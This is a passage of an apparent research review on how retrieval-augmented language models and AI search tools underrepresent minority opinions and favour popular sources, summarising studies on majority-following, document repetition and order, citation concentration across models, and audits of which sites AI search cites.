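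To score the summaries, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, read a summary of other people's opinions and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their own view. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. The output of this judge is a representativeness score between 0 and 1.

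They looked for minority opinions in two ways. For the test on all ten questions, they turned each opinion into an embedding and searched for outliers with a standard measure, the local outlier factor:

LOF(x) = average density around the 20 nearest neighbours of x / density around x

A value well above 1 means that an opinion is more isolated than its neighbours. The researchers searched within each stance on two-sided questions and within clusters of similar opinions on open-ended ones. For the second method, they recruited 1,000 new participants for each of two questions and asked whether their own opinion differed from that of most people in the country.

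| How minority opinions were identified | Questions | Shortfall in representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | all ten | 0.036 |
| Random groups of the same size | all ten | 0.001 |
| Outliers | tariffs | 0.03 |
| Outliers | AI in daily life | 0.04 |
| Participants' own description | tariffs | up to 0.08 |
| Participants' own description | AI in daily life | about 0.02 |

Outliers' scores were lower on average for all 18 models, with shortfalls ranging only from 0.031 to 0.040. One point on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the average shortfall of 0.036 is small in practice, at about 0.29 of a point. The average would be about the same if three in ten people with unusual opinions rated the summary one point lower than everyone else did and the rest rated it the same. The largest shortfall, on tariffs, is about two-thirds of a point.

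All these figures are the judge's predictions, not people's ratings. Its representativeness scores correlated at 0.47 with human ratings on the ten questions, but at only 0.20 on two new ones. If the judge gives lower scores to opinions with unusual wording, that would itself create a shortfall, and the random groups could not reveal it because most of their members use ordinary wording.

The outliers are also not minority viewpoints in the usual sense. Because the search ran within each stance, an outlier could belong to the larger side. One participant thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. For most purposes, a summary would be no worse for omitting the kombucha opinion, and a summary that gave each opinion space in proportion to its frequency would represent that opinion poorly by design. The people who described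 themselves as a minority were mostly not the outliers, and opinions that met both definitions made up less than a tenth of those that met either. Many of these people sounded unsure of themselves but said much the same as others. The shortfall for this group on tariffs is harder to excuse, since it is larger and few of them said anything eccentric.

### One document on each side

A simpler experiment gives the model one document for each answer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages supporting each answer. They gave five models one passage from each side, in both orders, and had them answer using only those passages. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported.

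Passages whose embeddings were closer to the question's won more often with every model except GPT-4. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference. The researchers then edited the passages. A passage won more often after they added an opening line identifying the question it was about. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered the win rate.

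A passage that repeats the words of the query, which retrievers already tend to favour, could therefore gain a second advantage when the language model chooses a side. This second advantage may be smaller today, because these models are now old and the strongest of them did not follow the main correlation.

### Following the majority

Real search results rarely contain one document per side. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested unequal numbers on 200 questions with two correct answers each. One answer always had one supporting document, and the other had one, two or three. A response from Llama-3.3-70B counted as correct only if it gave both answers. The model's accuracy fell by up to 8% as the number of documents supporting the other answer grew, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to drop the answer with less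 support.

That is a modest loss, but the test was easy in one respect, because the two answers to each question did not contradict each other and the model could include both without weighing them. The questions were ambiguous because people or things shared a name, as the basketball player Michael Jordan does with a professor. When the researchers instead added as many as three documents with a false answer, accuracy fell by 46%. They reduced the loss from unequal numbers of documents by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate, so that one copy argued for the answer in a lone document.

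*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with an average of 9.2 web documents each. The documents split almost evenly overall, so many majorities were narrow. When four models read all the documents on a question, their answers matched the majority side 68 to 73% of the time.

Some of that agreement did not come from the documents, because adding them changed the answers to only 10 to 22% of the questions. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority 69% of the time and changed 12% of its answers, so it would have agreed with the majority at least 57% of the time without the documents. Search results and training data both come largely from the web, which may be why they tend to agree.

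A yes-or-no format also exaggerates the loss, since a written answer can report both sides, though newer models often fail to do so clearly. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting passages on 100 contested questions. They split each answer into individual claims and had a language model check every claim against every passage. For between 51 and 54% of the claims, at least one passage supported the claim and at least one other contradicted it. Two prompts that asked for more balance changed this share by two points or less, and the stronger prompt made Qwen3's answers slightly worse.

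Their second measure is the share of contradicting passages among those that take a position on a claim, averaged over all claims. It was between 0.15 and 0.17 with the ordinary prompt. If about half of the claims are contested, at most about a third of the relevant passages disagree with a typical contested one. The models therefore mostly stated what most of the passages said. The scoring rule exaggerates this tendency somewhat, because a passage that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. An answer that gave each side its own sentence might also score badly, depending on how the checking model treats claims such as "some experts believe".

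### Copies, fragments and famous sources

Siding with the majority of documents on a factual question is reasonable if the documents are independent. Suppose each document has a 60% chance of being right. When four independent documents disagree with a fifth, the four have a 77% chance of being right. If the four are copies of one report, there are only two sources, and each is equally likely to be right.

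Language models do not reliably make this distinction. Naphade gave models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. The models changed their answers on 63 to 68% of the questions when the documents were distinct, and on 70 to 77% when they were rewordings of a single document. Distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but rewordings became more effective as the number grew. Document quality may partly explain this, since three-quarters of the documents in the collection were rated "weak" and ten distinct ones could include several that barely argued the point. When the model also saw a document from each side at the start, repetition became much less effective in Llama-3.1-70B, though not always in the smaller models. A single complaint among the hotel reviews might therefore add a second view and also reduce the influence of four copies of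 the same praise.

How a system divides evidence into records can affect a language model's answer even when the words stay the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words of evidence for one side either as one record or as four records of 40 words. They measured how likely each of four small models was to give that side's answer rather than the opposite one. Splitting evidence from a single document raised this likelihood by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging evidence from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The effect had the same direction when both versions had six slots and the same length, so extra headings and labels cannot explain all of it.

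In seven of eight comparisons, splitting the 160 words into four records added more influence than lengthening a single record from 40 words to 160. Operators of RAG systems make this kind of choice when they set passage length. If a system splits a long favourable review into four passages and leaves a short complaint whole, the praise gains weight even though it still comes from one guest. However, the largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, and Liu, Zhou and Wang found that the response to grouping varied between models, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is uncertain.

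Language models can also have their own popularity bias. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or other subject, each attributed to an invented source. The models tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Most also preferred governments and newspapers to individuals. Repeating the less trusted source's claim could reverse the preference, but further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

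A system whose retriever ignores popularity could therefore still favour popular sources if the documents include circulation or follower counts. That may be sensible for a disputed date of birth, because a large newspaper has more to lose from an error. It makes less sense for opinions, since having 50,000 followers doesn't make a reviewer a better judge of street noise. A similar preference could affect which scientific papers a model cites.

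### The order of the documents

The order of documents can affect a model's answer even when neither side has a majority. Naphade gave models one document for each side and swapped their order. Models kept their initial answer more often when the document that agreed with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5%, which is small compared with the effect of repetition.

Results differed in other tests. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) set written evidence against numerical data. Order affected nearly all the models, and the written evidence had more influence when it came last. In the deliberation study, position made no consistent difference when GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model summarised up to 1,000 comments. Order may matter less when a model summarises many comments than when it chooses between two answers.

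These differences make it hard to predict how document order affects minority views in RAG. If the retriever ranks the majority's documents higher and the model gives more weight to early text, both stages disadvantage the minority. If the model gives more weight to late text, a complaint ranked fifth could benefit from its low rank. An operator can test for order effects by shuffling the documents and comparing the answers.

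### What the model already believes

Parametric knowledge can favour one side before the model reads any documents. Naphade measures how far the documents move a model with a quantity called plasticity, the average change in the probability of answering "yes":

PL = average of | P(yes | question, documents) − P(yes | question) |

The paper gives a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, which suggests that the larger model was ten times as resistant to change. This probably overstates the difference. The figures are close to the changes in each model's average probability of "yes" (0.007 and 0.078), in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Llama also changed 12% of its answers and DeepSeek 17%, a much smaller difference. A curve fitted to ten models gives a more believable decline in plasticity, from about 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to 0.12 at 70 billion.

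When up to ten distinct documents all opposed a model's initial answer, the four models still kept that answer on about a third of the questions. This favours whichever view the model learned in training. On a famous debate, that is likely to be the common view, although it could be a minority view that is well represented in the training text.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence against relying on parametric knowledge to fill gaps in the documents. They tested three models on AmbigDocs, a set of questions about names that several people or things share. Without documents, the models gave every valid answer to 1–4% of the questions. With documents, they did so for 41–54%. This is a harsh test because the models may not have known some of the obscure namesakes, but the researchers also noted that models without documents tended to give one valid answer and stop.

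### From skewed documents to skewed answers

These tendencies could reduce or increase a retriever's skew. A few studies measure both retrieval and generation in the same system, but they compare categories of people or topics rather than viewpoints. They can therefore show how an imbalance passes from retrieval to generation, but not how often a minority opinion disappears.

Avula, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems*, used 46 topics from a TREC evaluation of fair search, with target shares for gender and geography. They turned each topic into eight questions, such as what factors had shaped it. For the retrieved list, a group's exposure is the attention its passages would get from their ranks. For the answer, it depends on how many sentences the group's passages support, with extra weight for sentences that are central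 to the answer. The researchers scored both stages with the same formula:

unfairness = Σ (exposure of group g − target for group g)², summed over all groups

Nearly all the skew in retrieval carried over to the answers when the model received few passages. With eight passages, each extra unit of unfairness in retrieval was associated with 0.97 extra units in the answer. The figure fell to 0.80 with 16 passages and 0.77 with 32. The link is strong partly because of how unfairness is measured, since an answer can credit only the passages the model received. If the link also holds for viewpoints, making the retrieved set more balanced has a good chance of making the answer more balanced. However, the measure does not record which group is favoured, so an answer could be as unfair as its sources while favouring a different group.

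A model's answers can be less skewed than the text it reads. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) asked models questions such as which of two people was the secretary, with too little information to tell, so the right answer was "unknown". When they added ten retrieved sentences that expressed stereotypes, all 16 models moved towards the stereotyped answer on gender questions. The reasoning model o4-mini went from 2 to 10 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Sentences that reversed the stereotypes usually moved the answers the other way.

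Zhang and colleagues call the increase amplification, but they compare each model with the same model without documents. All ten sentences leaned one way, and no model's score rose by more than 14 points, so the answers were far less one-sided than the documents. The effect was much smaller when the question itself contained clear evidence about who the secretary was. A skewed set of documents thus seems to matter most when the model has little other evidence, as is usual with an obscure hotel.

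Generation can also add skew. Avula and colleagues found that answers were less fair than the retrieved passages at all three sizes, though the difference narrowed as the number of passages grew. Larger models were generally fairer. Some of the added unfairness may arise because an answer usually draws on only some of the passages it receives, which makes a second cut like the one after retrieval. If five hotel reviews match the 60/40 split and the answer uses two of them at random, its split can be 100/0, 50/50 or 0/100, but not 60/40. A second cut would also explain why the difference narrows with more passages.

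In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) tested whether retrieval helps some queries more than others. They had two models write short Wikipedia articles from their titles, and titles from the articles, with and without ten retrieved documents. They scored the results by word overlap with the originals and compared four levels of topic popularity, as well as groups based on topic age, article age and the title's place in the alphabet. Retrieval raised the average scores for articles, but it mostly widened the gaps between groups. When Gemma-2-9B wrote geography articles with BM25 retrieval, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring popularity groups grew from 8 points to 21.

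The alphabetical groups are a useful check because a title's place in the alphabet should hardly matter. For the same model, task and retriever, the gap between those groups also grew, from 4 points to 11. Part of the widening is therefore probably noise, with an average of 36 queries per group. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it does not show that unpopular topics did worst.

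Dehghan and McDonald tried to trace the gaps to three causes: how many of a group's documents the retriever returned (exposure), how much those documents improved an answer when used alone (utility), and how many of them supported the final answer (attribution). The three usually correlated with accuracy in the same direction as each other, but the correlations were positive in some tests and negative in others. Each correlation compared only four groups, so its sign could easily change by chance. The negative correlations may also come from groups that started with low scores and had more room to improve.

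Retrieval sometimes narrowed the gaps instead. For geography titles, it cut Gemma's popularity gap from 25 points to between 10 and 14. Gemma had been very uneven without retrieval, and the documents supplied some of the information it lacked. Here the retriever corrected the model, which is possible only when the documents cover the neglected topics.

A model can correct for a skewed set of sources more easily when the minority view appears somewhere in the input. If four reviews praise a hotel and one describes a sleepless night, the model can report the complaint and the reason for it, although the majority view and the repeated praise make this less likely. If all five reviews are favourable, they contain no sign that a complaint is missing. The model would have to draw on training data about the hotel, search again, or tell the traveller that its answer was based on only five reviews.

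## Experiments on which papers AI systems cite

Scientific papers allow a direct test of whether language models favour what is already popular, because databases record how often each paper has been cited. In some experiments, the model gives references from memory, while in others it chooses from a supplied set of papers or can search for them.

### References from memory

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers that appeared online after its training data ended. The researchers gave GPT-4 each paper's abstract and introduction, with the citations anonymised, and asked it to suggest the missing references without searching. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers. The median citation count of these real papers was 1,326 higher than that of the papers the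 human authors had cited. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

Invented papers have no citation counts, so leaving them out could inflate the gap. If GPT-4 recalls a famous title correctly but garbles an obscure one, the obscure one counts as invented and is left out. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) dealt with part of this problem in a larger study. They gave GPT-4o the details and abstracts of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked for as many references as each paper had. They then compared the real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of the most-cited works in its actual reference list. The suggestions still had more citations. About 90% of the real suggestions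 were among the top 10% most cited papers in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the human references.

In 2023, Petiska had ChatGPT write literature reviews in ten areas of environmental science. According to Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT favoured older, highly cited papers from well-known journals. Their own paper, *Who Gets Recommended?*, tested three models by requesting 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI, but the results are harder to interpret. The abstract reports a preference for highly cited work, but in machine learning the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the benchmark list, which the researchers had compiled partly by citation count. They also counted any suggestion with fewer than 100 citations as false, so they could not have detected a preference for obscure papers.

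Algaba and colleagues suggest that models favour much-cited papers because those papers recur in the training text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) provides some support. GPT-4.1 produced 100 references on 20 computer science topics; 15 references were fully correct and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. This shows that models memorise much-cited papers better, though not that they choose them more often.

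A model could also exaggerate a paper's popularity without preferring famous papers as such. Suppose 40% of authors who make a certain claim cite paper A, and the other 60% are split equally among six other papers. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly but always gives the most likely answer will cite A 100% of the time.

### Choosing from thirty papers

A RAG system chooses from documents it has retrieved, so its citation choices could differ from those of a model working from memory. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested which papers models cite when the candidates are in the prompt and nothing shows which are popular. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. All had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics. The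 researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, reassigned the publication years at random, and hid the venues and citation counts.

They then wrote 120 prompts and put 30 randomly chosen papers in each, so every paper appeared about 30 times. Half of the prompts asked for a short literature review and half for a position piece, with at most ten citations. For comparison, they replaced each model's citations with the same number of random picks from the same 30 papers. The twelve papers picked most often, a tenth of the collection, received 15.6% of the random picks rather than 10%, because some papers are picked more often by chance. In all eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the twelve papers the model cited most received a considerably larger share.

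| Selector | Citations going to the top tenth of papers | Papers never cited, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random picks | 15.6% | 0 |

The papers that received no citations are the clearest sign of a stable preference. A paper has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a prompt and, with random picking, about a one-in-three chance of a citation once it appears. The chance that it gets no citations in 120 prompts is therefore

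(1 − ¼ × ⅓)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.00003

At that rate, almost no collection of 120 papers would contain one that was never cited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could leave 20 uncited only by repeatedly skipping the same ones.

The limit of ten citations was essential because in trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the researchers could not distinguish the models' choices from random ones. A model's preferences therefore matter most when it has many more sources than it can use. They can affect a literature review based on hundreds of papers more than an answer about a hotel based on five reviews.

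### One ranking shared by eleven models

The models largely agreed on which papers to cite. For each model, Alemohammad and colleagues measured how often it cited each paper when shown it, then subtracted the rate for random picks. The resulting preferences had an average correlation of 0.65 between models. After correction for noise, the average correlation was 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. When the eleven models saw the same 30 papers, 2.5% of the candidates were cited by all of them and 19% by none. If the models had chosen independently, these figures would have been about 0.0005% and 1%.

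The models tended to cite papers on core methods more often than papers on applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the most cited, while a paper on 3D object detection was among the least. A keyword-based index of how strongly a paper leaned towards methods over applications had a correlation of 0.54 with the models' shared ranking.

The models' preferences might have come from memorised information about how often each paper is cited. To test this, the researchers had models reword every title and abstract, then ran GPT-5 mini again. When a rewording kept the meaning, GPT-5 mini's preferences stayed almost the same (correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 after correction for noise). In another test, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different paper's record, which had its own invented author, year and list positions, and the preference followed the text.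 The invented surnames still accounted for about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, although they carried no information about the papers.

GPT-5 mini therefore responds mainly to what an abstract is about. It could still recognise a paper by its ideas, and Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models have learned which papers people generally cite or share a tendency to choose papers that read as citable. In the second case, the favoured papers need not be the popular ones, and the concentration would not be popularity bias in the usual sense.

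### Would experts choose the same papers?

A general review of knowledge distillation might reasonably cite papers on core methods before papers on 3D object detection. To test whether experts would choose the same papers as the models, the researchers gave 53 of the prompts to eight people who knew the field. The twelve papers the experts chose most often received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random picks and 24.5 to 31.9% for the models on the same prompts. The experts only selected papers, whereas the models wrote whole texts, but the models' choices were still concentrated (22.9 to 34.5%) when they only produced a list.

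One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so this comparison is mostly between eleven models and a single reader, whose choices also looked random when analysed alone. The experts' pooled preferences in one half of the prompts hardly predicted those in the other half (a correlation of 0.03), although even one expert might be expected to favour some papers consistently. They may have found most of the papers about equally worth citing. The main reader may also have tired and chosen carelessly, since 41 prompts with 30 abstracts each meant considering 1,230 abstracts. The comparison is good evidence that the models are more consistent than these experts, but it can't show that the experts chose better.

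### Why mixing models helps little

If one company's model overlooks certain papers, an operator could try alternating between models from several companies. This removes only the preferences that the models don't share. When L models contribute equally, roughly,

remaining excess = shared part + individual part / L

Mixing all eleven models equally removed 28% of the average model's excess overlap, the amount by which reference lists overlap more than random ones would. According to the formula, the models share about 69% of this excess, so adding any number of similar models could remove at most about 31%.

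Alemohammad and colleagues also searched for the best mixture of models, which still left 55% of the excess when tested on prompts they had not used to choose it. That mixture used only the three models with the least concentrated citations. The best single model left 60%, so choosing the right model achieved most of the reduction that mixing could.

### When models write the papers

The researchers next added model-written papers to the collection. Each of eight OpenAI and Google models wrote 120 papers per round, which joined the candidates for that model's next round. The researchers left out the Claude models because they could not keep to the ten-citation limit over repeated rounds. By the last round, the 120 real papers made up a twelfth of the collection, and a list of 30 papers contained 2.4 of them on average.

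The models cited a real paper 33% of the time it appeared at the start of the experiment and 63% at the end, while the rate for random picks stayed near 32%. Competition explains part of the increase, because the models cite a real paper more often when the other places in the list go to model-written papers, which they cite less readily. Within a single round, each additional real paper in a list lowered the others' chances of being cited by up to 3 percentage points, depending on the model.

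Real papers' share of all citations still fell from 100% to 15.6%, because they appeared so much less often, but that was about twice what random picking would have given them. The models' preferences also differed much more for model-written papers, with a correlation of 0.20 between models, compared with 0.68 for real papers.

A citation never made a paper more likely to appear again, so this was not the feedback loop in the click and link models. The AI systems' preference for real papers may also partly reflect the papers' quality.

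### What a better ranker could not fix

A few papers received a large share of the citations even though no ranker chose the 30 papers and the models saw no popularity signal. A perfectly unbiased retriever would therefore not remove this kind of concentration in a RAG system, because it arises when the language model selects among its sources. An operator who wants to know whether some sources are underrepresented has to check the citations as well as the retrieved documents.

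It is uncertain how far the result extends to minority viewpoints, because the experiment covered one technical field and the papers differed mainly in subject rather than in their position on a disputed question. Omitting 3D object detection from a general review, for example, does not suppress a dissenting view. The preference for central topics could still affect how a model represents opinions, for instance if it treated noise as a side issue in a summary about a hotel's rooms and service, but an experiment on knowledge distillation papers cannot establish the size of that effect.

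In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2026) had four models choose the most relevant references for 660 articles in 22 fields. The candidates were works that the articles really cited, each given invented authors who were either all men or all women. When women's papers were the minority in a pool of at least 30, GPT-4o and two Claude models tended to choose men's papers at a higher rate. An evenly split pool produced no significant difference. When women's papers were the majority, they were generally chosen in about the same proportion as their share of the pool, so the evidence that models favour male majorities is stronger than the evidence that they favour majorities in general. The invented names were unrelated to the papers' arguments, but the result fits Avula and colleagues' finding that answers can be less fair than the retrieved passages.

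### Literature-search and deep-research tools

Specialised tools search scholarly databases instead of relying on a model's memory. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, tested Asta, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that retrieves passages, reranks them and writes a report from up to 50 of them. They asked it ten questions about the study of science. Of the 262 references in its reports, 56 (21%) had more than 100 citations and 28 (11%) had none. Asta can find uncited papers, but without a comparison group we can't tell from these figures whether it favours popular ones. Semantic Scholar, the database it searches, gives weight to highly cited papers.

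Asta's references also changed between runs. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa repeated the questions four days later, between 34% and 95% of the references in each original report reappeared. This makes the reports hard to reproduce, but it might help less prominent papers, since a paper left out of the first report can appear in the second.

Following references can greatly extend a search. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) built a tool that reads a whole paper, writes keyword queries and follows the bibliographies of the papers it finds. They tested it on 250 computer science papers by checking how many of each paper's references it recovered. Recall rose from below 20% with ordinary searches to above 80%, but only in a list of 10,000 candidates. The best version's first 100 results contained just 22% of the references. Following bibliographies might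 also favour popular work, because a much-cited paper appears in more of them. The researchers measured relevance and topic variety, not citation counts.

Other tests also found large gaps. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven deep-research agents by asking for studies published before 2005 on how a heart protein binds calcium. Even the best agent missed about half of the 19 papers on an expert's list. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared five tools on a collection of 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The tool that cited the most articles included all 18 substantial ones, but only because it cited nearly everything. Low recall leaves room for bias but doesn't show which kinds of papers tend to be missed, since a tool might miss an old study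 because it is obscure or behind a paywall.

Human reference lists are also a biased standard. Sahu and colleagues found that 5.1% of human citations went to the citing authors' own work or a co-author's, compared with about 2% for the best AI rankings. An outsider with good work but few connections might therefore gain from AI search even if it favours famous papers.

Evidence from actual use also suggests that AI can broaden what researchers cite. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that authors who adopted language models cited work that had fewer citations and was on average 0.38 years younger, a small difference. They were also 12% more likely to cite books, although this difference was not significant in one of the three preprint archives. Adopters may differ from other authors in ways that affect what they read. Citing more books may not help obscure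 work either, since Algaba and colleagues note that books typically collect more citations than articles. Still, this study measured what authors finally cited, whereas the experiments on memory measured a model's unaided suggestions. People who search with AI and then choose for themselves may well end up with a wider range of sources.

### Papers that disagree

An AI tool that finds less-cited papers does not necessarily find dissenting ones. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa included questions that had caused controversy among specialists, but they analysed the cited papers' dates, journals and citation counts, not the views expressed in them.

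*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on dissent. The researchers removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. A language model then labelled each sentence as supporting, contrasting or neutral. Contrasting citations include contradictory findings, rival approaches and older methods that the new paper improves on. They made up 19% of the human citations but only 11 to 17% of the models'. One paper had cited a study that found language models unable to reason in practice about what other people think. In its place, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper, which argued that this ability might have emerged.

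If models write fewer critical citations, less-known work could also get less attention. The papers that human authors cited in contrasting sentences were more recent than those they cited in supporting sentences and had fewer citations, with an average of 322 compared with 583. In supporting sentences, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the humans' choices. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, where two models chose less-cited papers than the humans did. But all six models chose older papers than the humans did in those sentences, by 1.6 to 3.3 years.

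Access to web search did not make GPT-5.1 write more contrasting sentences. Liu and colleagues let the model search the web for 599 gaps, a third of which had held contrasting citations. Its share of contrasting sentences was 10% with search and 11% without. They reported the results for tone but not for the popularity of the cited papers, so it is unclear whether search made the model's choices less concentrated on famous work.

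The task may account for some of the missing criticism, because the model usually saw only one sentence on each side of the gap, but giving it the full paragraph and the abstract made almost no difference. A model that always wrote the most likely kind of sentence would also produce too few contrasting citations, since most citations are neutral. That would not explain why five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than the human authors did.

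## Audits of AI search: which sources it cites and how wide a range of claims it gives

The companies that run AI search don't publish how it picks its sources, so outsiders audit it. They send it a batch of questions, record the pages it cites and look up how popular or partisan the sites are. An audit tests the whole pipeline as people use it, but seldom shows which step caused a result. Two findings from audits seem to conflict: AI search gives a large share of its citations to a few sites, but it mostly cites less popular sites than ordinary search returns.

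### A few favourites and a long tail

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 366,087 citations from Search Arena, a platform where people put a question to two AI search models and pick the better answer. The citations came from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models used between March and May 2025. Yang focused on the 9% of citations that went to news outlets.

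| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. The outlets cited differed considerably between companies but only slightly between models from the same company.

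Perplexity has a higher Gini coefficient than Google even though its top 20 outlets receive a smaller share of citations. Yang explains that Perplexity's models cite many outlets only once or twice, and these outlets' small shares raise the coefficient. A service can therefore score as more unequal because it cites more small outlets.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited citations to all kinds of sites by typing 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into the public web pages of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 7,675 different sites. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of the sites were cited only once. Citations were most concentrated in ChatGPT (Gini coefficient 0.65) and least concentrated in Copilot (0.49).

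The most-cited sources in this audit were mostly reference and official sites. Government sites received a third of the citations to the top 25, and Wikipedia received 15.2% of them, or about 3.6% of all citations. Few news outlets made the top 25, so the concentration that Yang found in news is mostly a separate phenomenon.

Both audits show that AI search favours some sources over others, but neither put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, so they don't show whether its preference is stronger. Yang notes that earlier audits found news in ordinary search was also concentrated on a small number of popular outlets.

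### Less popular sites than ordinary search, with one exception

Two audits did make the comparison. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to ordinary Google search and to five AI systems, including AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its ordinary results. They looked up each site in Tranco, a ranking of the million most popular sites. The list included 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results, compared with 81 to 86% for the five AI systems.

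On average, 53% of the sites that AI Overviews used were missing from Google's top 10 results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,439 queries for which all three gave sources. The study also used Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity.

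| Share from the 1,000 most popular sites | Google search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Across all sources combined, AI Overviews barely differed from ordinary search. The gap was much larger for the first source, which readers are most likely to notice. Both AI systems were also less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions.

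For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent 11,372 English queries to Google as if from up to 243 countries. They report that AI Overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites significantly more often than ordinary results did, and to less popular sites significantly less often.

The disagreement may come from the measure of popularity. Aral and colleagues used a list from the network company Cisco that ranks domains by how often devices look up their addresses, which software does even when nobody is visiting a page. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, cites a 2018 study in which the major lists of top sites disagreed on most of their entries. The studies also covered different countries and queries. Aral and colleagues' headline result is less clear in their supplement, where 23.3% of the domains cited by AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's top million, compared with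 21.2% of those in ordinary results. This may be because the headline result compares the two within each query and country. The gap in popularity between AI Overviews and ordinary results therefore seems small enough for its direction to depend on the method, but the evidence that Gemini cites less popular sites is stronger.

Several audits have found that AI search cites different sites from ordinary search. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries and found that 37% of all the sites appeared only in AI search. But they compared six AI services with two ordinary engines, and any six services would turn up many sites that two others missed. Overlap can also be low between ordinary engines. On a sample of 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues found that Google's ordinary results had less in common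 with Bing's than they usually had with Google's AI Overviews.

### How both findings can hold

Concentration measures how a service divides its citations among sites, while popularity measures how well known those sites are on the web. A service can cite a few sites far more often than the rest and still cite mostly little-known sites.

Suppose an ordinary search engine and an AI service each return 1,000 links. The search engine gives two links each to 190 famous sites and one each to 620 little-known sites. The AI service gives ten links each to 24 famous sites and one each to 760 little-known sites. Little-known sites get 76% of the AI service's links, compared with 62% of the search engine's. But the 24 famous sites get 24% of the AI service's links, while the search engine's 24 most-linked sites get less than 5% of its links.

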